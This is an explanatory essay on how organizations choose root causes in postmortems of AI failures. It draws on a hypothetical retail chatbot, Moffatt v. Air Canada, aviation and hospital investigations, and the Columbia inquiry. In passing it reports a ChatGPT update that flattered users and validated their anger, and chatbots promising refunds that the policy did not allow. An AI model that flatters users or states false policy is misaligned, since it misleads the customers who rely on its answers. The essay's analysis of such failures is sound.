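# How organizations decide what caused an AI failure: incentives and root causes in incident postmortems

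## What a postmortem records and why a failure has several causes

A postmortem is a written review of what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what the organization will change as a result. Software companies have long written them after outages, and AI companies now write them too. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took to resolve it, "the root cause(s)", and the follow-up meant to prevent a repeat. Real-World SRE's *Postmortems* notes that other organizations call it a retrospective, an incident review or a root cause analysis. The optional plural in Google's definition matters because a failure nearly always has several causes, and whoever writes the postmortem has to decide which of them to call the root.

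In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer runs a support chatbot on its website. A customer who has assembled a sofa bed asks whether she can return it, and the chatbot replies that she can and will get a full refund within five days. The company does not refund assembled furniture. Over nine days the chatbot makes the same promise to about three hundred people, and the support manager has to write up why.

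She soon finds several possible causes. The chatbot's software had retrieved last year's returns policy, which allowed refunds on assembled goods "in some cases, after inspection"; this year's policy allows none. The language model that wrote the answer left out those conditions and presented the refund as certain. Until the spring, a support agent had approved every message that promised money, but the product team removed that step because it kept customers waiting. Testers had asked for two weeks to try refund questions before launch, but the executives refused because they had set the launch date to meet the autumn sale.

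The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, decided a real dispute of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, a traveler could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but the reply linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. It never learned why the chatbot was wrong, since Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". It didn't need to know, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The ruling settled who pays, but not whether the fault lay in a model, an outdated text or something else, or even whether the chatbot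 used a language model.

### The parts of a language model product

Locating such a fault requires names for the stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's postmortem on a ChatGPT update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, describes two stages of fine-tuning. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

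The finished model is only one component of the product a customer uses. Another is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. Companies can change it quickly. When the flattering update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI's staff edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, but restoring the older model took them about 24 hours, starting on Monday. A third component, retrieval software, searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, which is how the retailer's old policy got into the chatbot's answer.

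Serving software runs the model on its hardware and carries text in and out. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), bugs at this level made the answers of Anthropic's model Claude worse in August and early September 2025. The application is the software built around the model and the serving software. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed Anthropic's finding that three faults in the software surrounding the model, not the models themselves, had degraded its programming tool Claude Code. One bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. To a user, all of these faults look like the AI getting worse.

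### Four layers and the but-for test

The retailer's causes fall into four layers. The model layer is what training and fine-tuning produced. The data pipeline covers the text the model learned from and the text it receives through retrieval. Product decisions are the prompts, settings and checks that a team adds or removes, and leadership choices are the dates, budgets and priorities the team works under. The support manager could accurately record a cause from any of these layers, but each would require a different repair.

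| Layer | A true root-cause sentence | The repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model stated a conditional refund as certain. | Retrain or replace the model |
| Data pipeline | Retrieval supplied last year's policy. | Delete the old page |
| Product decision | The product team removed human approval of refund promises. | Restore the approval step |
| Leadership choice | Executives set a launch date that left no time for testing. | Change who may overrule a request for tests |

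The boundaries between these four categories are rough. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays, and The Decoder reported that users soon found the tool less intelligent. The company reversed the change on April 7. Users had experienced a product decision as a fault in the model. A serving bug fits none of the four neatly, although shipping the code was also a decision. Other schemes divide causes differently. Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells failure investigations, describes working backward from an incident through model behavior, feature generation (the preparation of a model's inputs), data pipelines, software infrastructure and "operational context". Its list has no separate category for executives' decisions.

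All four sentences in the table are true because each names a but-for cause, something without which the failure would not have happened. The term comes from law, where courts ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of cause in fact. In the chatbot's case, the model would have had no condition to drop if this year's policy had been in the store. A model that kept the condition would have told the customer to wait for an inspection. A support agent who knew the policy would have stopped the message. Two weeks of refund questions would very likely have exposed the error.

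An engineer can test the policy page's role by swapping the page and asking the question again. Nobody can rerun the launch with a later date, so the claim about leadership is only "very likely" and rests on a judgment about what testers would have found. The evidence about the policy page is better, which gives a writer an honest reason to stop there.

The but-for test has two further limits. It counts too many things as causes, including the customer's own question and the retailer's decision to sell sofa beds. It can also miss causes. If two outdated copies of the policy had been in the store, each enough on its own to mislead the model, deleting one would have changed nothing, so neither would count as a but-for cause. Lawyers call this overdetermination, and courts generally hold each wrongdoer liable anyway. The retailer's case is the ordinary kind, in which several factors are each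 necessary but sufficient only together. The Encyclopedia notes that the law commonly holds a single contributor fully liable in these cases too.

### Proximate causes, root causes and contributing factors

Investigators also use other terms to rank causes, but not all in the same way. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) set out common definitions because the agency's own guidelines and training courses used several. It defines a proximate cause as the event or condition that immediately preceded the failure and directly produced it. Root causes lie further back. There are usually several, and the overview places them in organizational matters such as budgets, staffing, policy and management decisions. In its example, the lights go out because a fuse has blown, which is the proximate cause. The fuse blew because a wire shorted, the wire shorted because nobody had maintained the wiring,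 and nobody had maintained the wiring because the maintenance budget was too small. Replacing the fuse and repairing the wire would restore the lights but leave every other neglected circuit as it was.

For the chatbot, the proximate cause is the message that promised the refund. (Lawyers use "proximate cause" to mean a link between act and harm close enough to justify liability, so the phrase can mean more to a court than an engineer intended.) Under NASA's definitions, the root cause would have to lie with the people who removed the approval step or refused the tests. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, from the US Department of Energy, is looser. It tells investigators to select one direct cause and "the root cause", which it calls "the stopping point in the assessment of causal factors". In practice too, the root cause is the cause that the writers treat as fundamental, usually the one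 at which they stopped investigating.

Causes that the writers don't name as the root cause usually become contributing factors, but definitions of that term conflict. NASA defines a contributing factor as something whose removal would not by itself have prevented the failure, which excludes every but-for cause. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international rulebook for investigating air accidents, includes anything whose absence would have made the accident less probable or less severe. This broader sense suits company postmortems better. In them, a contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, and that the writers did not name as the root cause. The retailer's launch date can therefore pass the but-for test and still be listed as a contributing factor.

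Some safety researchers would drop the idea of a root cause altogether. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that well-defended systems break down only when several small faults combine, none of them sufficient alone. He thinks people single out one cause because of a social need to blame something specific, not because they understand the failure technically. A case study in Google's later *Postmortem Culture* chapter fits this pattern. A bug in maintenance software took thousands of servers offline at once, which was possible only because the limits on how fast the software acted were too loose. Cook's argument shows that no necessary cause is *the* cause, but some may still deserve more attention than others. A retailer with one engineer free this week has to choose between working on the policy page and the approval step. NASA's overview, which expects several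 root causes, advises teams with limited budgets to estimate how much each one contributed. The problem comes when a team treats its choice of what to repair first as an explanation of why the failure happened.

### Who writes postmortems and who reads them

The people closest to the failure usually write the first draft of a postmortem. At Google, a team writes one when an incident crosses a preset threshold, such as a certain amount of downtime or any data loss, and anyone with a stake in the incident can also request one. Senior engineers review the draft and ask, among other things, "Was the root cause sufficiently deep?", which is a matter of judgment. The team then shares the postmortem with other engineers and files it with earlier ones.

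Engineers read a postmortem to learn what to repair. Executives want to know whether the problem is over and who to hold accountable, and customers want to know whether they can rely on the product. Regulators and courts may read it to find out what the company knew and when. Few documents serve all of these readers, so companies commonly keep a detailed internal version and publish a shorter one or nothing.

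Companies often release the public version of a postmortem in stages. During the 2025 Claude faults, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of incident notices, told customers on September 12 that the company had identified "the root causes", but did not name them. The technical postmortem came five days later. In a passage reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company said that it does not typically share this level of technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified an exception. OpenAI published two posts about the flattering update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentioned desirable qualities with "unintended side effects" and listed remedies. Willison (2025), in a note on the longer second post, recalled having called the first "relatively thin". The second, published on May 2, discussed reward signals, missing tests and the decision to launch.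 Outsiders seldom see the internal document behind either kind of post, so they mostly have to guess what the company cut.

Public readers may also read very little of a report. The international pilots' federation complains in IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that air accident reports run to hundreds of pages, but the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes". Under ICAO's rules, naming a cause does not imply fault. The federation answers that the label still implies blame, and wants investigators to write "contributing factors" throughout. Australia, Brazil and several other countries already avoid the word "causes". The federation has an interest here, because such a paragraph may name its members' decisions. Its point about placement still holds, since moving a fact to a different heading can change who gets the blame.

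### What politics means in a postmortem

The support manager's draft lists all four causes, but the company's template has a single box for the root cause. The head of product, who must approve the document, asks whether the launch schedule is really in scope. An engineer has already deleted the old policy page and can show that the fix works. The final version, which contains no false statements, gives the root cause as an outdated document in the retrieval store and mentions "a compressed release schedule" among the contributing factors.

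Politics here means the effect of interests and authority on which of several true causes is named the root cause. People have an interest in the answer when it could lose them a budget, a promotion, a customer or a lawsuit. They have authority when they can set the questions, edit the draft or sign it off. Both can influence the choice even when everyone acts in good faith. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), an essay by the engineer John Allspaw on Kitchen Soap, lists ordinary pressures that push software teams toward a single cause. Managers want a quick answer and perhaps someone to punish. Engineers find their own mistakes uncomfortable and want the inquiry over. The full story is also too complicated to keep in mind all at once. In a comment on the essay, a reader gave the blunter example of a vice president of engineering who needed a face-saving way to tell the board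 that the problem was solved.

Selecting which true cause to report is different from lying or making an honest mistake. If the logs had shown that retrieval supplied the current policy, and the manager had knowingly blamed an outdated one anyway, she would have been lying. If she had misread a date in the logs and believed the page was old, she would have made an honest mistake. Better evidence can correct the mistake and expose the lie, but it does much less against selection, because the reported cause is true. A critic has to argue that the report should have given another true cause instead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* does this with the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users. In its long postmortem, OpenAI gives a technical account in which several changes together weakened the reward signal that had held flattery in check. OpenAI also concedes that launching despite some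 expert testers' unease "was the wrong call". The Georgetown brief draws on the same document and emphasizes the premature release.

Someone who leaves a cause out of a postmortem so that readers will believe something untrue comes close to lying, even if every sentence is accurate. Readers can rarely tell from the document whether that was the intention.

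## How investigators choose which cause to name

The retailer's support manager changed her root cause because a colleague who had to approve the draft objected to it. In a real investigation, investigators make much of the choice earlier, without pressure from anyone. An investigator works backward from the failure, asking what led to each cause, and eventually stops. Where she stops depends on what she knows how to fix, the method she follows, and what she considers normal at the company.

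### Where the search stops

The facts of an accident don't determine where the search for its cause should end. An investigator could trace the retailer's outdated policy page to an engineer who forgot to delete it, then to a team in which nobody owned the page, then to a budget, and eventually to the founding of the company. In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators end the search with a stop rule, usually an unspoken one. They trace events backward until they run out of information, or until they reach something that is familiar enough to be accepted as an explanation and that they know how to fix. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen calls the rule "pragmatic" because its purpose is to end the analysis.

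The outdated page is a familiar problem, because engineers see stale documents all the time, and it is fixable, because deleting one takes a minute. A launch date that executives refuse to move is just as familiar, but the support manager can't fix that herself. The chief executive can, and might have traced the causes back further.

Rasmussen also tied the stop rule to the purpose of the inquiry. Someone who only wants to understand the accident can stop once the story makes sense. Someone assigning responsibility looks for a person who made an error while in control of their own actions. Someone trying to improve the system looks for a point where a change would prevent later accidents, which may be somewhere else. A company postmortem usually has to serve all of these purposes with one root cause.

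The search can also end because information is missing, and some kinds of information are more likely to be missing than others. The retailer's software logs every document the chatbot retrieves, but perhaps nobody took minutes when the executives turned down the tests. Even a complete log can mislead investigators. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how badly designed devices cause errors, observes that the search for causes "has to stop somewhere" and typically stops at a human operator. If a device mishandles an operator's attempt to correct a mistake, its log may record the result as what the operator asked for. An investigator who trusts the log will then attribute the device's error to the operator.

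In the popular "5 whys" technique, an investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer until she has asked five times. The fixed number replaces her judgment about when to stop. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) reports that the World Health Organization, England's National Health Service and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, all promote the technique, but that its popularity is not due to evidence that it works.

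The number of questions in the "five whys" method is arbitrary, but the first answer distorts the result more, because it largely decides which department the fifth will point to. A manager might ask why a chatbot promised a customer a refund. If she answers that retrieval supplied last year's policy, her next questions will lead through storage and deletion to a missing item on an engineering checklist. If she answers that no support agent read the message, they will lead through customer waiting times to the product team's targets and the executive who set them. Both chains of answers are true, and both are five answers long.

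### What the method looks for

Most investigators work from a manual, a template or a training course, and each of these contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which kinds of factors matter. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared the models in eight investigation manuals. All eight used what they call complex linear models, in which several chains of cause and effect, some starting from long-standing weaknesses, combine to cause the accident. The manuals generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organization and information.

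The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model and then typically become the list of things to fix. They studied manuals, so their evidence shows what instructions investigators receive but not how closely they follow them. Investigators can routinely leave a manual's heading for organizational factors blank, but adding a factor that the form has no place for is harder, because they must first decide that the form is wrong. An engineer at the retailer who worked through Exponent's list, which has no separate category for executives' decisions, would quickly find the old policy page but would have no particular reason to ask who had set the launch date.

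Using a broader accident model helps, but investigators still have to choose which causes to include. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes the choice of events in an accident chain, and of the conditions that link them, as subjective. The psychologist James Reason's model, built to draw attention to organizations, pictures their defenses as slices of cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a paper on how such pictures affect risk analysis, warns that a superficial reader may see only a longer chain of events and simply move the blame from frontline operators to managers.

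### Why people pick the abnormal factor

People tend to call only one condition "the cause", even when another was equally necessary and equally visible. John Stuart Mill thought this had no philosophical justification, since the real cause is the whole set of conditions. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe accept that the conditions are equal in the causal structure, but argue that the way people select among them follows a pattern and is useful.

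Their main example concerns a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left. If either had left a pen, there would have been no problem. In an earlier experiment by Knobe and a colleague, some participants rated the statement that Smith caused the problem, and others rated the same statement about the assistant. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average rating was 5.2 for Smith and 2.8 for the assistant.

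Hitchcock and Knobe explain the difference by which alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal happening instead, and if that would have changed the outcome, they call the abnormal event a cause. They seldom imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one, so they hardly consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen she was entitled to. "Normal" here combines what usually happens with what ought to happen under moral rules, company policies or the way a machine is meant to work.

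The participants may really have been answering a question about blame. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people two stories in which someone or something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame. Of these people, 327 were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a hospital drug requires signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor. The doctor signs in breach of hospital policy, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at once, although only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers' ratings showed the same pattern.

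These results make it hard to explain the effect by blame alone. They are weaker evidence that people strongly endorse the abnormal cause, since the doctor's rating of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale and stands out mainly because participants rejected the pharmacist. Participants also read only a few lines of text that spelled out the rule, whereas investigators spend weeks with documents and with colleagues who disagree about what the rule was.

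That disagreement matters in a company because whoever writes the rules can influence which root cause is named for a later failure. Suppose the retailer's launch checklist requires two weeks of testing. The executives who refused the tests then broke a rule, and anyone reading the file will notice. Suppose instead that the checklist lets executives decide how long to test, but tells engineers to delete old policies on the day a new one takes effect. The refusal is then an ordinary business decision, and the engineer who forgot the page is the one who did something wrong. The chatbot, the policy page and the three hundred customers are the same in both cases.

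Such a rule can have this effect even if it is unfair. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a factory, run by wealthy and corrupt owners, that makes dolls most families cannot afford. Breaking its production rules might not be morally wrong, but they think the rules would still work as norms of proper functioning, like the correct position of a wire. Repetition can have a similar effect without any rule. If executives overrule the testers before every launch, people at the company will come to see this as a normal part of launching.

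### Dividing responsibility between a committee and an engineer

The but-for test works especially poorly for decisions that many people make together. Suppose an eleven-member committee decides by majority vote whether to launch a product, and all eleven members vote yes. The product contains a bug written by one engineer, and it causes harm that required both the launch and the bug. If any one member had voted no, the launch would still have passed 10 to 1. The test therefore counts the engineer's bug as a cause, but none of the eleven votes.

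*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, grades how responsible each factor is for an outcome. A factor counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change in the other circumstances, subject to conditions that rule out spurious cases. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

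One member's vote would decide the launch only if five colleagues switched to no, making the count 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each member scores 1/6. The bug was already decisive, so its k is 0 and its score is 1.

| Cause of the harm | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One yes vote, carried 11–0 by majority | 5 | 1/6 |
| One yes vote, carried 6–5 by majority | 0 | 1 |
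| One yes vote, carried 1,001–0 by majority | 500 | 1/501 |
| One yes vote, where any member can veto | 0 | 1 |
| The committee's approval, treated as one event | 0 | 1 |
| The engineer's indispensable bug | 0 | 1 |

After a failure, committee members may feel that the launch would have gone ahead whatever they did, and the scores quantify that feeling. The larger a unanimous committee is, the more accurate the feeling is for each member. An investigator who goes through the people one at a time will find a decisive engineer and a group of people who each made little difference. But the committee's approval as a single event scores 1, the same as the bug. The members' scores are low because the decision is divided into eleven parts, not because it mattered less. If the rule gave each member a veto, so that every yes was necessary, all eleven would score 1 for the same votes.

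The scores also don't add up to a fixed total. Those for the eleven votes come to 11/6, even without the bug's. Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degree of responsibility always lies between 0 and 1 but does not act like a probability. It would be a mistake to read the scores as showing that the engineer was six times as guilty as a committee member.

The score also depends on which causal model someone chooses. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model records only who threw, Suzy's throw scores 1/2, because it becomes decisive only if Billy does not throw. If the model also records whose rock hit, her throw can score 1, because the fact that Billy's rock missed the bottle can be held fixed. Chockler and Halpern note that holding this fixed may be unreasonable, since Billy's aim was perfect.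 If it isn't held fixed, Suzy's throw scores 1/2 again.

A separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what people knew. It is the responsibility a person should have expected an action to carry, averaged over the situations they thought possible beforehand. Suppose the engineer had tested her code and saw a 2% chance of a harmful bug. Her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. A committee member who had read the testers' warnings might have put the chance of harm at 60%. If he expected a unanimous vote, his degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.1, five times the engineer's. These percentages are invented, but the result depends on such estimates, which is why lawyers argue over what a defendant should have known as well as what he knew. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each person, and say that moral questions require both.

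### What aviation reports name

Aviation has a longer record of published investigations than almost any other field, and researchers who have counted the causes named in them have reached conflicting results. In *People or Systems?* (2009), the human-factors engineer Richard Holden examined US National Transportation Safety Board reports on major airline accidents between 1999 and 2006. By his count, investigators attributed 96% of the accidents in large part to the flight crew and named people as the only cause in 81%.

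Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, and Johnson, of the University of Glasgow, tested the complaint that accident investigators look for someone to blame. They analyzed the board's major investigations in aviation, shipping, rail, road transport, pipelines and hazardous materials, and concluded that it is false. Investigators consistently explored organizational factors and cited them more often than "simple" human errors.

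The two counts cover different sets of accidents, so they need not contradict each other. They may also differ because a report can cite a factor without naming it the main cause. Holloway and Johnson studied reports on Canadian aviation accidents between 1996 and 2003 and found that the reports attributed most accidents to human error. Many also mentioned management and regulation, but more often as contributory causes than as primary ones. The investigators had evidently looked at the organizations, but they tended to rank what they found there below the crew's mistakes.

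In his essay *An Accident of History* (2000), the historian of science Peter Galison describes two conflicting demands on air accident reports. A full explanation requires adding more and more causes, but lawsuits, repairs and the wish to hold someone responsible all require a particular place where a different action would have changed the outcome. He also shows how easily a human cause can be redescribed as a technical one, and the reverse. If a pilot misses a reading, the instrument also failed to make it noticeable, and if a part breaks, people designed or inspected it.

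One of his cases is Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982, hit a bridge and crashed into the Potomac River. The safety board's statement of probable cause listed only things the crew did or failed to do. They did not switch on the engines' anti-ice system, they took off with snow or ice on the wings, and the captain continued the takeoff when his attention was drawn to odd engine readings. The contributing factors the board listed were the long wait after de-icing, the Boeing 737's known tendency to pitch up when its wings are contaminated, and the crew's limited winter experience.

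Seven years later, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst and disabled the aircraft's hydraulic controls. This time the board gave the probable cause as weaknesses in United's inspection process, which had missed a crack in the disk. Board member Jim Burnett dissented because he wanted the statement to also name the manufacture of the defective disk and the design of the aircraft. He and his colleagues had the same evidence about how the disk broke, but disagreed about how many causes the official statement should name.

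### What hospitals do with their findings

Hospitals offer evidence about the remedies that follow from an analysis. Since 1997, the Joint Commission has required American hospitals to carry out a root cause analysis after serious incidents. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 analyses that one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State performed between 2001 and 2008. Teams of six to eight people, including doctors and nurses in leadership positions, had 30 to 60 days to interview those involved and agree on a report.

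Only 106 of the 302 analyses proposed any solution. The researchers counted 499 solutions in those analyses and sorted them by type. The count of 499 comes from the paper's results and table; its abstract gives 731.

| Type of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Process change | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Policy change | 44 | 8.8% |
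| Counseling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to information technology | 23 | 4.6% |
| Institutional change | 9 | 1.8% |

Training, counseling and reminders about existing policy together make up 42% of the total. Safety engineers consider such measures weak. They prefer to remove a hazard by design or put a physical guard in front of it, and they warn people about it only as a last resort. In one case, a surgical team had left a sponge inside a patient. The analysts judged that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the event partly to human error and proposed that managers re-emphasize the policy at staff meetings. Because they took the policy as the norm, they aimed the correction at the person who had departed from it.

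The hospital analyzed 25 cases of objects left inside patients during the eight years, yet such cases kept occurring. Kellogg and colleagues blame weak solutions, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it because they had no comparison hospital that used stronger ones and could not examine the details of each case. They saw what the teams proposed but not how a team got from a cause to a remedy. Their evidence is also old and comes from one institution, though they believe other large American hospitals work in a similar way.

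*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues, under the heading "political hijack", that hospital investigators work to strict deadlines, lack independence from the organization they are investigating, and have to preserve relationships with colleagues and superiors. A team may therefore stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organization considers beyond its remit or capacity to change. The final report may not even reflect what the team discussed. The article is an argued review and does not measure how often this happens. It cites estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the actions that root cause analyses recommend.

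Peerally and colleagues open with a surgeon who implanted the wrong lens in a cataract patient, then operated again to correct the error. The investigators found that there had been two lenses in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon individually responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens. Peerally and colleagues also point out that some causes lie with drug and equipment suppliers, which a hospital cannot order to make changes. Investigators then tend to assign the responsibility back to the hospital. A retailer that rents its language model from another company is in a similar position.

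Politics is probably only part of the explanation. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) starts from the ideal that investigators identify the causes and then fix them. Earlier research had attributed departures from this ideal to cognitive and political biases. The paper argues that the wider range of factors in modern accident models also applies to investigations. Investigators work with deadlines, budgets and tools that other people chose. If such conditions help explain a nurse's error, they should help explain a thin investigation report.

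*The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of research on community mental health services, found that over 80% of the literature treats root cause analysis as the dominant approach. The main criticism in that literature is that the method oversimplifies causation, and one study in the review reports that investigators in mental health rarely find a root cause at all. Part of the difficulty may lie in the subject, since much of this research concerns suicides, which are harder to predict than a surgical sponge left inside a patient.

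### The *Columbia* investigation

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established the physical cause with unusual certainty. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. When engineers fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across. Foam loss was a familiar problem with an available cure, so an investigator following Rasmussen's stop rule could have stopped there.

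In its report later that year, the board went further and concluded that NASA's organizational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It criticized investigations that find a technical flaw, connect it to someone's mistake and stop. The usual response is to repair the part and replace or retrain the person, and everyone then believes the problem is solved. The board itself traced the causes back through schedule pressure and years of tight budgets to compromises made when the shuttle was first approved.

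*Columbia* also shows that people can come to see an abnormal event as normal when it keeps recurring. The external tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the board had usable images. The shuttle's design did not allow for this, but the earlier flights returned safely, and managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. By 2003, anyone who judged by experience rather than by the design rules would have considered foam loss normal and had little reason to look for its causes.

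The board's claim about culture rests on a different kind of evidence from its claim about the foam. It had documents, interviews and a comparison with the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but no test of whether the same mission would have gone differently with a larger budget. Its conclusion that culture contributed to the accident as much as the foam did is therefore a judgment, though it concerns a problem that repairing the tank would not have fixed.

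### When a fixable cause is a reasonable place to stop

Investigators have to stop tracing causes at some point, and the most remote causes are often the least useful. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* gives the example of Chernobyl, which one can interpret as part of the collapse of the Soviet Union. That may be true, but a plant manager can't act on it. The paper also reports a worry that the shift from blaming individuals to describing systems has gone too far, leaving nobody accountable for anything. Naming "culture" as the cause can be as convenient as naming "human error", particularly for an individual who did behave badly.

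Hitchcock and Knobe offer a more positive defense, arguing that people pick out abnormal factors because these are usually the best ones to change. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided the rejection by writing without "and", but finding another reviewer is a better plan because it will also work for other papers. Similarly, if a worker forgets to oil a machine that she is responsible for oiling, the factory should get her to do it rather than assign the task to a colleague, whose own work might then go undone. Restoring a system to its design usually takes less knowledge and coordination than inventing a way around the fault.

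This is a good argument for deleting the retailer's old policy page today. It is a weaker argument for ending the investigation there, because it depends on the rest of the system being sound. The hospital's sponge-counting policy had the same standing as the rule about oiling the machine, but sponges were still being left inside patients. When a failure keeps recurring after everyone has been reminded of the rule, the rule itself may be at fault. Whether a cause is fixable also depends on who is investigating. A support manager can delete a page, a head of product can restore the approval step, and only an executive can move a launch date. If the support manager writes the postmortem alone, she will tend to read "the nearest cause we can fix" as the nearest cause she can fix herself.

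A better test is whether the repair would prevent the next failure of the same kind. The retailer will change its returns policy again next year, and someone may again forget to delete the old version. Deleting this year's leftover page won't prevent that, but a support agent who reads every refund promise would probably catch the mistake. The manager may still have good reasons to stop investigating at the leftover page, such as having no records of the launch meeting or no authority to question the people who attended it. If she writes those reasons next to the root cause, readers can tell why she stopped, and someone with more evidence or authority can continue the investigation.

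## What each answer costs the company and the people in it

Suppose the retailer's support manager does get hold of the minutes of the launch meeting. She can truthfully write that executives refused two weeks of testing, or she can leave the root cause as an outdated policy page. Naming the page would take up a minute of an engineer's time. Naming the launch decision could delay the next launch, commit the retailer to a testing budget and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. It could also lose her the goodwill of the people who decide on her promotion. Since both explanations are true, these consequences may well determine which one she writes.

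### Who pays for each answer

Besides the four layers, a postmortem can blame a user's mistake or an outside attacker. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) matches each party to a kind of legal claim. Developers face product liability for defective products. Companies that deploy a system face negligence claims for failing to take reasonable care. Users face contributory negligence, meaning that their own carelessness helped cause the harm. The cause a postmortem records therefore suggests whom to sue and on what grounds, although a court may not need a recorded cause, as the Air Canada case showed.

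| Recorded cause | Likely cost to the company | Who inside it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining, a delayed release, doubts about every product that uses the model | The model team, or a supplier if the company rents the model |
| Data pipeline | A quick repair, unless the data include personal information | The team that owns the data |
| Product decision | A slower or more expensive product, a possible negligence claim | The head of product |
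| Leadership choice | Later launches, bigger testing budgets, nervous investors, evidence that the company knew of the risk | Executives |
| User error | Annoyed customers but little repair work | Nobody, unless the user was an employee |
| Outside attacker | Notices to customers, questions from insurers, a security review | The security team |

These entries are inferences from how liability and budgets work, not measurements. Contracts can change them. For instance, a supplier that has promised to compensate customers for faults in its own service would rather find the fault in a customer's settings.

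A single fact about who knew what can also move a failure from one row to another. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say wrongly denied care their doctors had approved. According to Killoran and Park, the families allege that the tool had a 90% error rate (in either its denials or its predictions), and that UnitedHealth knew this but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. A high error rate is a fault in the model. Continuing to use the model after learning of the errors is a leadership choice, which is far more expensive for the company to have on record. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the algorithm only as a guide. By that account, an investigation should examine the reviewers' judgment.

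The user in "user error" can also be one of the company's own employees. Killoran and Park cite a February 2026 Tom's Hardware report that an AI coding tool had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon attributed the outages to user error. Amazon sells AI coding tools, and a defect in one would worry everyone who has bought it, whereas a user's mistake calls only for better instructions or tighter permissions. Amazon may still have been right about the cause.

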